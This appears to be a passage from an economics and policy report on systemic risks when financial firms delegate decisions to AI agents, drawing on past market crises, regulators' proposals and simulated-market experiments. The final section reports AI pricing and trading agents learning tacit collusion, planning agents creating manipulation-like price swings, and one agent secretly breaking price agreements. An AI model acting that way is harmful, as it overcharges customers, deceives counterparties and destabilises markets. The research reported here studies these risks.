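Each firm decides how much to delegate based on its own costs, which could lead all of them to delegate too much. Suppose each of 100 lenders can save £1 million a year by dropping human checks. Each lender that does so raises the expected cost of a credit crisis by £3 million a year, spread equally over all 100. It saves £1 million and bears only £30,000 of the added cost, so it goes ahead. If all 100 do the same, each saves £1 million a year but bears £3 million a year in added expected costs.

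Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for cyber attacks. In their model, firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage each firm's failure does to the others. They therefore argue for regulating the whole system, since no single firm can fix the problem on its own.

Competition on speed may add to the pressure to drop human checks. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, buyers' agents favoured whichever seller answered first, so a seller that paused for a person to check its offers would have lost business.

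Much depends on how large the £3 million is compared with the losses the firm itself bears. Knight Capital bore most of the cost of its own bad software release, and a firm that expects to suffer for its mistakes has good reason to be careful. Delegating slowly can also be harmful. The FSB warns in its final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that firms without AI may be less able to detect and manage cyber threats. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, welcomed the FSB's recognition of this. If dropping checks harms other firms while better fraud detection protects them, firms could be delegating too fast in lending and too slowly in security.

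### Why some insurers exclude AI losses

Insurance could slow the race, because insurers usually charge more to customers who take more risks. But some insurers have tried to avoid the risk altogether. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them sell business policies that exclude claims linked to AI, including AI agents. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

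Their reasoning essentially follows from the formula for the variance of an average. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. It expects to pay £100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay between about £70 million and £130 million in almost every year, so it can set a price and hold a modest reserve. If all 10,000 customers use the same model and all claim in the same year, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £10 billion in the other. The average payout is still £100 million a year, but the £10 billion year would bankrupt the insurer.

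Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent got prices or medical diagnoses wrong, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims. Insurers also find it difficult to judge how likely a model is to make an error when they can't inspect it.

The exclusions are decent evidence that insurers take correlated errors seriously. They are weaker evidence that a mass failure is likely, since insurers avoid both risks they know to be high and risks they can't estimate. The exclusions also give firms more reason to limit what their agents can do, but if an uninsured firm delegates anyway and goes bankrupt, its customers may have nobody to claim compensation from.

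### How much slow adoption protects the economy

All of these dangers grow with the amount that firms delegate, so the most general reply is that firms delegate slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its abilities. A bank that could let an agent approve loans still has to rewrite its procedures, satisfy its auditors and decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. Gong similarly expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents serving as supervised assistants, monitoring systems and execution tools with tight limits.

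Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, and Barr said that, as far as he knew, nobody was yet using generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale. Firms may also be doing less with AI than they claim. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend treating banks' claims about AI with some skepticism, because there is no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return on it.

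Official concern about AI also covers much more than delegation. In a survey for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. They pointed to cyber attacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and the possibility that disappointing AI profits would lower share prices. A crash in AI shares could do great damage even if no firm had delegated any decisions to AI agents.

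Slow adoption is a good reason not to expect agents to cause a crisis in the next few months, but it is less reassuring over several years. Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The average pace may also be misleading, since ten firms hold most of the high-materiality systems in the British survey. And slow institutions are a protection only if they use the time to prepare. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem to think institutions aren't using it well, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

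### Safeguards that regulators propose

The broadest set of proposals is the FSB's list of 12 practices, which it drafted in June 2026 and finalised on 15 October. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a menu for firms rather than an international standard. Under the draft, large, highly connected firms should do more than small ones, and important uses of AI need more care than trivial ones.

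Four of the practices concern the whole firm. The board should set the direction and oversee it, somebody should be responsible for each part, and the firm should have a framework for managing AI risks and keep learning as the technology changes. Another six apply to each use of AI. The firm should rate its materiality and risk, choose a suitable model, look after the data, understand how far it can explain the results, test and monitor performance, and arrange human oversight. The last two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers, including the risk of depending too much on one supplier.

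The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between the draft and the final text. In the draft, it suggested human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a certain size, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). In the final text, it asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. That seems right, since a manager who thinks of an agent as a new clerk might expect it to ask the questions a person would.

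The practices are sensible for one firm, but most of them do little about failures across many firms. A lender could follow all 12 and still use the same model as 99 others, because its board can't see what the others have bought. Under the twelfth practice, each firm manages its own dependence on a supplier, which it can do properly without making the system more varied. Similarly, approval triggers suit a single agent about to make one large payment, but they would do nothing about 200,000 agents that each move £10,000, especially as those agents belong to the customers and not to the bank.

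Breeden's ideas fit those problems better because they apply to the whole market. She suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action agents take, and said existing rules weren't written with autonomous agents in mind.

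British regulators still think they can do a lot with those rules. The FCA told MPs in October 2026 that it wasn't yet asking for new powers over AI, according to The Legal 500. It will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, which would give it the kind of record that voluntary databases lack, at least for finance. It also plans to develop a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability with the industry, other regulators and AI labs. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

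Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happens with AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this in April and said it was already running scenarios and simulations. One of its projects, Logos, uses simulated markets to study AI agents as portfolio managers.

None of these proposals yet resolves the practical problems of a market-wide kill switch. An exchange would need to know which orders come from agents, but many orders will come from a mixture of agents, older programs and people. Stopping only the agents could remove buyers as well as sellers, and with fewer buyers, each remaining forced sale would push prices down further.

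## Past episodes in which many firms relied on similar automated systems

American stock exchanges extended their use of trading pauses, a simple kind of market-wide stop, after automated programs took part in a brief crash in 2010. That crash is one of several episodes in which many firms used similar software, or depended on the same supplier, and got into trouble at the same time. The systems were simpler than today's AI agents, but the losses were real, so these episodes are the closest we have to a test of the arguments about shared models, forced sales and lost suppliers.

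### Computer-driven funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the US reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month so far. Nearly all of them used computer models to choose shares. The wider stock market rose on two of the three worst days, and most other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses on those two days.

These funds typically bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of shares that the models rated poorly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. Because the two halves offset each other, a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect the portfolio. But a fund that closes such a portfolio quickly has to sell the shares it owns and buy back the ones it sold short, which moves prices against every other fund with similar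 positions.

Hedge funds don't publish their holdings, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) used a test strategy as a stand-in. Across several thousand US companies, the strategy bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best-performing ones. The paper calculated what it would have earned each day from 1995 to August 2007.

| Day in August 2007 | Test strategy | S&P 500 share index |
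|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy's daily return normally varied by about half a percentage point, so the three losing days were highly unusual. Yet a fund that followed the strategy all week without borrowing would have lost only 0.43%.

However, most of the funds had borrowed. The test strategy's average profit had fallen from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007, probably because more money was invested in the same opportunities, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund that chose its positions by recent price rises, and held positions worth eight times its capital, would have lost about 31% on the Wednesday and Thursday alone. Funds with such losses cut their positions,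 which pushed prices further and caused the funds to miss much of Friday's rebound.

The comparison with 1998 is the best evidence that crowding mattered. In August of that year, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was heading for collapse, yet the test strategy showed no sign of stress. The same method of picking shares was apparently harmless when fewer people used it with less borrowed money. But two Augusts are a small sample, and much else changed between 1998 and 2007.

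In a later paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo looked for the start of the selling in about 805 million trades made between July and September. They ranked the 1,500 companies in a broad share index by five popular measures, such as profits relative to share price. If funds that used those measures were closing their positions, trading should have been unusually heavy in the companies at the top and bottom of the rankings, and it was. In early August the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading between companies, far more than at any time earlier in the year. Khandani and Lo date one wave of selling to 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and another to 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m.

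Buyers had also become scarce. By 26 July a $5,000 trade moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. From 8 August some traders who normally buy what others are selling seem to have withdrawn, perhaps because they were losing money too.

The slide ended on 10 August without anyone ordering a halt. Khandani and Lo think it ended because new money came in to buy shares that had become too cheap. They think it began when one or more large funds sold quickly, possibly to cover losses on unrelated mortgage investments. They stress that this is speculative, since they never saw any fund's records. In their first paper they wrote that some people in the industry knew exactly what had happened. By the second they doubted it, because each fund knew its own positions but not how many others held the same ones. A lender choosing a credit model today likewise doesn't know how many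 other lenders use the same one.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American companies dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Investors had been nervous all day about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010). Bart Chilton was a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price).

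The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. The investor wanted to protect its existing shares against a fall. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time" (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

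That rule is sensible if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. But on 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. They bought about 3,300 of the contracts, then started reselling them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

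At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price stopped falling, and buyers came back. Individual shares fared worse because many firms' programs had shut down when prices moved unusually. With hardly any buyers left, some shares traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

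In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used exchange records, rarely available to outsiders, that link every E-mini trade to an account. They grouped accounts by how they traded and compared 6 May, the day of the crash, with the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders behaved much the same while prices collapsed as they had on the calm days. These traders didn't start the crash, but in a 2014 version of the paper the researchers concluded that the traders contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

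The fast programs don't appear to have malfunctioned in the 2010 crash, which came largely from programs doing what their owners had designed them to do. A firm that had tested its fast trading program on the previous three days of trading would have found nothing to fix. By contrast, Knight Capital's runaway program two years later was a fault in one firm's software.

It is less clear how much the selling program contributed to the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing very large fake sell orders that day, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The 2010 findings don't mention him. His orders may have made the market more fragile before the crash, though researchers disagree about how much they mattered.

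### Trading pauses after 2010

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. From 2013 the exchanges replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price and trigger a pause if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also tightened the older rule for halting the whole market, which now stops trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13% and 20%.

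The whole-market halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, although nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. Pauses in individual shares and funds worked less well on 24 August 2015, when exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them. Many affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders were reluctant to buy a fund while trading in some of its shares had stopped, because they couldn't easily work out what it was worth.

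### Petrol stations in Germany

Similar systems can also do harm without a crash. Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost. The economists had very detailed prices because German stations have to report every price change to the competition authority, but they didn't have a list of which stations had bought the software.

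Researchers used changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. If a station suddenly starts changing its price much more often, or responding much faster when a rival changes its own, it has probably switched to software. Most of these sudden changes came around the time the software went on sale, which suggests the method works, though it will have misclassified some stations.

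A station might buy software just when its local market is changing, so comparing adopters with other stations isn't enough. The economists therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters to adopt the software. A chain is unlikely to sign up nationally because of conditions in one small town, so measuring how its decision affects a single station is closer to a fair test. The test is still imperfect because headquarters might change other things at the same time.

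Petrol stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting pricing software. If the software raised profits by predicting demand or cutting costs, these stations should have gained too, so the gains elsewhere probably came from weaker competition. The clearest evidence comes from places with exactly two stations, where a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The rise took about a year to appear. If the margin was 8 cents a litre, for example, a 28% rise would add about €1.10 to the price of a 50-litre tank.

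This can happen without the stations communicating. If a station cuts its price by 2 cents and a person at the rival station notices the next morning, the cut brings in a day of extra customers. If the rival's software matches the cut in five minutes, the first station gets five minutes of extra customers and then earns 2 cents less on every litre. After enough failed attempts, its own software can learn that cutting the price is unprofitable. Competition law generally forbids agreements between rivals, but it is much harder to apply when two programs have each learned not to cut prices.

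### Rent-setting software in the United States

In the German study, each petrol station's software could watch its neighbours' published prices. The case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, involves private information. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter article by two of the petrol study's economists that shares its title, describes this kind of arrangement as a hub with spokes. The software supplier is the hub, and the firms that use it can end up coordinating through it without dealing with one another.

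The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on RealPage's rent-recommendation software in 2022, and the US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the department also objected to features that limited rent decreases and to meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

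RealPage denies fixing prices. It says that landlords are free to reject its recommendations, that the data was aggregated and anonymous, and that the software helped fill empty flats and led to lower rents. This defence is somewhat plausible, because a landlord who sets rents by habit may leave flats empty in a slump, when good software would recommend a lower rent.

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using rent-setting software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times than similar buildings without it, which suggests that the software helps landlords respond to the market. But a model in which the software's users coordinated explained the rents better than one in which they competed, and the economists estimated that coordination cost renters about $25 a month per flat. In December 2024, White House economists put the figure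 at $70. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what rents would otherwise have been, which may explain the gap.

The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, with no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The settlement bars RealPage from using competitors' non-public data to recommend rents and from training its models on data from active leases. RealPage must also redesign the features that restricted rent cuts, accept a court-appointed monitor, and cooperate in the case against property managers.

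A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's antitrust settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. The judge had approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March, and by July had entered a final judgment for another landlord, LivCor (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026)).

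In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft calls the federal case "much ado about nothing" because RealPage can still sell its software, and it thinks landlords can carry on mostly as before. That seems too dismissive, because the settlement does cut off the private data. But margins at the German gas stations rose without private data. If rent software can learn to raise margins from advertised rents, the settlement won't prevent it.

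### Outages at shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had stopped working. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but a disproportionate share belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand because the computers couldn't start up to download a fix. Most were working again within about a week. Delta, the worst-affected airline, cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, while some competitors recovered in a day or two.

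Google's failure in London on 20 October 2026 was more local. A fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in Google's London cloud region. The backup generators failed to start because the control system misjudged the loss of voltage, according to *Google Cloud* (2026) from the storage news site speicherguide.de. Work then moved to other zones and overloaded them, which prolonged the disruption.

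The outage lasted about eight hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* (2026). For several hours, customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers. Some Lloyds and HSBC customers couldn't log in, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales was also down. Because the Treasury has designated Google as a critical supplier, regulators could ask Google for an explanation.

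Microsoft's failure three weeks later was much larger. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November, and engineers had fully restored all services by the morning of 14 November. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. Hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' surgeries and community health services had trouble, some operations didn't go ahead, and some staff went back to paper records. A Toronto hospital network declared an infrastructure emergency, and the luxury goods company Richemont delayed its results. New Zealand's immigration service stopped processing visas, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft ‘deeply sorry’ as outage triggers global chaos*.

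The cause was a software defect that Microsoft had introduced in July. It did no harm until three things coincided: about 14% of the servers were out of service, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same gateway as email, and North American use was at its daily peak. Servers began to freeze, and Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes how the system automatically sent their traffic to the servers that still worked, which then froze too. At worst, more than 80% of the affected gateway servers weren't responding.

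Microsoft's engineers couldn't end the global outage just by undoing the faulty change. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the fix, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft now plans to divide its gateways into smaller, separate groups so that a failure in one can't overload the rest.

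The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion, or roughly $16 for each of Microsoft 365's 430 million users. The estimate is rough because much of the work was probably just delayed by a day or two. The emails eventually arrived, but cancelled operations are harder to make up.

Microsoft says AI didn't cause its outage, but the outage affected OpenAI, Anthropic and the many office workers who use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. AI suppliers can also have outages of their own. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes several outages of Anthropic's Claude in August and one of Google's Gemini. If a shop's refund agent runs on Claude and reads customers' emails through Microsoft, it would stop working if either service failed.

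In its November 2026 stability report, the Bank of England cited the Microsoft and Google failures as reasons for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). That is good advice for each firm, but Google's overloaded zones show that a backup also needs enough spare capacity for everyone who turns to it at once.

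### What spread, and what stopped it

| Episode | What the firms had in common | What passed between them | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Similar share-picking models, and debt | Price moves in the same shares | New buyers, after three days |
| May 2010 | Fast programs that avoid holding stock | Contracts that nobody wanted to keep | A five-second pause, then buyers |
| German petrol | Software that reacts quickly to rivals | Higher prices | No clear end |
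| RealPage | One supplier, and allegedly private data | Recommended rents | Lawsuits and settlements |
| Outages | One supplier | Loss of the service | Repairs, over hours or days |

Neither market episode depended on a common supplier. The funds of 2007 wrote their own models, which converged because they drew on the same research and share prices. Rules about provider concentration would not have helped. This supports the AI Consortium's worry that firms can fail together even when they use different models.

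Trading pauses help when the problem is the speed of automated trading, but not when it is debt. In 2010 the missing buyers needed only a few seconds to return. In 2007 the American stock market's nightly close gave indebted funds a pause of more than 17 hours after each day's losses, but the selling resumed the next morning. A pause would also do nothing about petrol prices or rents, which rise over months while every user of the software is satisfied with it.

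Several of the safeguards also made things worse. In 2007, risk limits required funds to sell after losses, which caused losses at other funds. In 2010, trading programs that shut down to protect their owners left shares without buyers. Microsoft's rerouting, meant to keep email running, spread the fault from one server to the next. Each of these measures works well when only one fund, program or server is in trouble, so firms that test their safeguards one at a time won't find the problem.

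The CrowdStrike and Microsoft incidents also show that releasing updates in stages helps with only some faults. CrowdStrike sent its update to customers more or less all at once, and later began releasing updates in stages so that a bad one stops a few machines first. Microsoft had already rolled out its July change over several weeks, but this did not catch the defect because it appeared only under heavy load on newer machines.

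### How far the episodes apply to AI agents

Most of these systems were much simpler than a modern AI agent. The selling program of 2010 followed a one-sentence rule. An agent told to sell 75,000 contracts might have noticed the price collapsing and stopped, or asked somebody. An agent managing a fund in 2007 might have read the news about mortgage losses and guessed which shares other funds would have to sell. Agents with such judgement, and cash to spend, could have ended both episodes sooner.

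AI agents could also have made these episodes worse. An agent that predicts what other funds will sell may sell first. The models funds used in 2007 reacted to prices and company accounts, whereas agents also react to news and rumours, so more kinds of information could lead many of them to trade the same way at the same time. Investigators needed nearly five months to explain the 2010 flash crash, when every program followed fixed instructions, and they might need longer to find out why thousands of agents changed their decisions.

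Like the reports of single firms' failures, these episodes can't show how often relying on similar systems causes harm. The test strategy made money on average in every year from 1995 to 2007, and for nearly all of that time funds with similar strategies traded alongside one another without trouble. Petrol pricing gives better evidence of what happens when firms hand the same decision to similar software and the software doesn't fail, because Assad and colleagues studied ordinary stations across a whole country rather than a famous disaster. The harm they found is smaller on any given day than the harm from a crash.

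## Simulated markets run by AI agents

In the German petrol study, economists had to infer which stations used pricing software and couldn't see how it worked. Researchers who build an artificial market know which program made every decision, and they can change one rule at a time and run the same market hundreds of times. They can also let AI agents make all the decisions, which doesn't yet happen in any real market. But they also write the market's rules, and a small change to those rules or to the agents can reverse the result.

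### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The best-known experiment uses programs far simpler than today's agents. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program sets a price, sees its rival's price and its own profit, and then sets another. The programs use Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each one keeps a table that estimates how much profit every possible price will eventually bring in every situation, such as "we both charged £120 last time". It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each round it corrects the estimate for the price it chose:

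new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and δ, slightly below 1, is the weight on future profit. If the old estimate is £50,000, the latest round points to £40,000 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is £49,000. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they can't send each other messages.

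The programs consistently learned to charge more than firms would under competition. With two firms, they typically earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program might never have discovered that a cheaper product sells better. So the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The table uses made-up numbers for two shops that buy similar coats for £60 and have settled on a price of £120.

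| Round | Shop A's price | Shop B's price | Coats A sells | A's profit | Compared with £6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 (forced) | £120 | 170 | £6,800 | +£800 |
| 2 | £95 | £95 | 115 | £4,025 | −£1,975 |
| 3 | £105 | £105 | 110 | £4,950 | −£1,050 |
| 4 | £115 | £115 | 103 | £5,665 | −£335 |
| 5 | £120 | £120 | 100 | £6,000 | 0 |

Shop A gains £800 in the first round and loses £3,360 over the next three, so the price cut costs it £2,560 overall. After a few such episodes, the program's estimates for price cuts fall and it stops making them. Calvano and colleagues found the same behaviour when the firms had different costs or demand, when there were more than two firms, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

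Programs can also end up charging high prices because they learn badly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to three other economists, that the outcome depends on whether programs try new prices at random or mechanically, and that programs that experiment at random do learn genuine collusion. Customers pay too much either way, but a regulator who wants to stop the overcharging would need to know whether the programs are colluding or learning badly.

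The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take nearly five years, so a firm would have to train its program in a simulation first. A program trained against a copy of itself may behave differently against a real rival's program.

### Language models that set prices

Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about business before they set any prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models, mainly GPT-4, set prices in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without any instruction to collude.

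The economists tested two versions of the instructions, both asking for the highest long-run profit. In one, they also told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they noted that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were higher with the first version, and the agents' notes showed more concern about starting a price war. A shop owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law.

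In Andon Labs' vending contest, where the agents could talk to each other, Opus 5 broke its price agreements by secretly charging less. In the pricing experiments, every agent sees its rival's price after each round, so a price cut can't stay hidden. Collusion may therefore depend more on whether rivals' prices are visible than on whether the agents can talk.

### Traders that hold back, and traders that plan ahead

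Collusion works differently in a financial market, where traders profit from information. If a few traders know that a share is worth more than its price and all buy heavily, the price quickly rises to the true value and the profit disappears. If they all buy slowly, the profit lasts longer, but each of them is tempted to buy more than the others.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced these informed traders with Q-learning programs. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes the rest of the market as a market maker who sets prices, long-term investors who ignore news, and "noise" traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The programs learned to hold back in two very different conditions.

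With little noise, a large price movement signalled that a program had traded too heavily, and the others responded by trading heavily too. The threat of this response kept them all cautious, much like the threat of a price war. With a lot of noise, programs sometimes lost money on heavy trades through bad luck and stopped trying them. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity", but it was profitable for all of them. With moderate noise, neither mechanism worked well and the programs competed.

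In both collusive cases, prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

The same three economists then gave the programs the ability to plan. A basic Q-learning program reacts to what has already happened, while a planning program also predicts how its trades will affect later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* also adds investors who buy because prices are rising and arbitrageurs who have limited capacity to correct wrong prices. Knowledge at Wharton's article *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presents the work to a wider audience.

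Suppose good news raises a share's true value from £100 to £105. The planning programs all buy, which pushes the price to £110. The trend-followers then buy because the price is rising, and the planning programs sell to them before it falls back to £105. This would be market manipulation if people arranged it between themselves, but the programs arrived at the same pattern without any arrangement, and it made prices more volatile.

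However, the scheme needs trend-followers who keep coming back, and real ones might change their strategy after enough losses or run out of money. The planning programs are also learning programs rather than language models, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model asked to manage a portfolio would do the same.

### Language models that ignore the crowd

Language models copied others less than people did in an experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, reported in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). Herding seems a natural worry with these models because they learned from human writing, and people often copy one another. The experiment repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals in London using four language models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

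In each round, eight traders buy or sell an imaginary asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that points to the right value 70% of the time, and everyone can see earlier trades. The agents must say what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. An agent that would buy in both cases is ignoring its private signal.

In one version of the market, the price fully reflects earlier trades. It starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase and about 84 after two. A third trader with a bad signal should value the asset at 70 and sell, while one with a good signal should value it at about 93 and buy. Acting on the private signal is always right here, and the language models did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals.

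In another version, the market maker thinks there is probably no news, so prices move slowly and reach only about 58 after two purchases. But a trader who has received a signal knows that there is news and that the earlier buyers probably had signals too. That trader should value the asset at about 69 even with a bad signal, and so does better by copying the earlier buyers. The language models acted on their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never copied, though copying would have been the better choice more than a third of the time.

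In nearly two thirds of the models' explanations, the model estimated the asset's value at 70 or 30 from its own signal alone and ignored what the earlier trades implied. This made the models independent, but it also led some of them to sell at 84 despite having a good signal.

After Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying is profitable, the agents copied in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version. Their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's play money. A fund seeking profits would presumably tune its agents similarly, which would make their decisions much less independent.

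The economists also tried red for good news and green for bad news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. If many funds had used the older model, they would all have bought on bad news without copying anyone.

In its normal form, the experiment gives every trader a separate signal, so it can't test what happens when they all act on the same information. Hansen and Lee say they define herding more narrowly than regulators do and leave out the effect of everyone using similar models. If a thousand agents read the same report about a company, they could all buy the same share even though each one faithfully follows its own information.

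### What happens when every agent reads the same false story

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how similarly models trade when they see the same information. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and true value. What remained of the trades was more similar among more capable models. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies.

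The average trade of a very large group of these models would still have about half the variance of a single model's trade, which corresponds to a correlation, ρ, of about 0.48. Such a group would therefore spread risk about as well as two independent models. The link with capability comes from only seven models, but the result is a warning to firms that hope to gain variety by buying from different suppliers.

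A later experiment simulated a market for one share, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. The market began with traders who bought and sold at random, and language models gradually replaced them. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The models' similar behaviour helped here because they were all correct.

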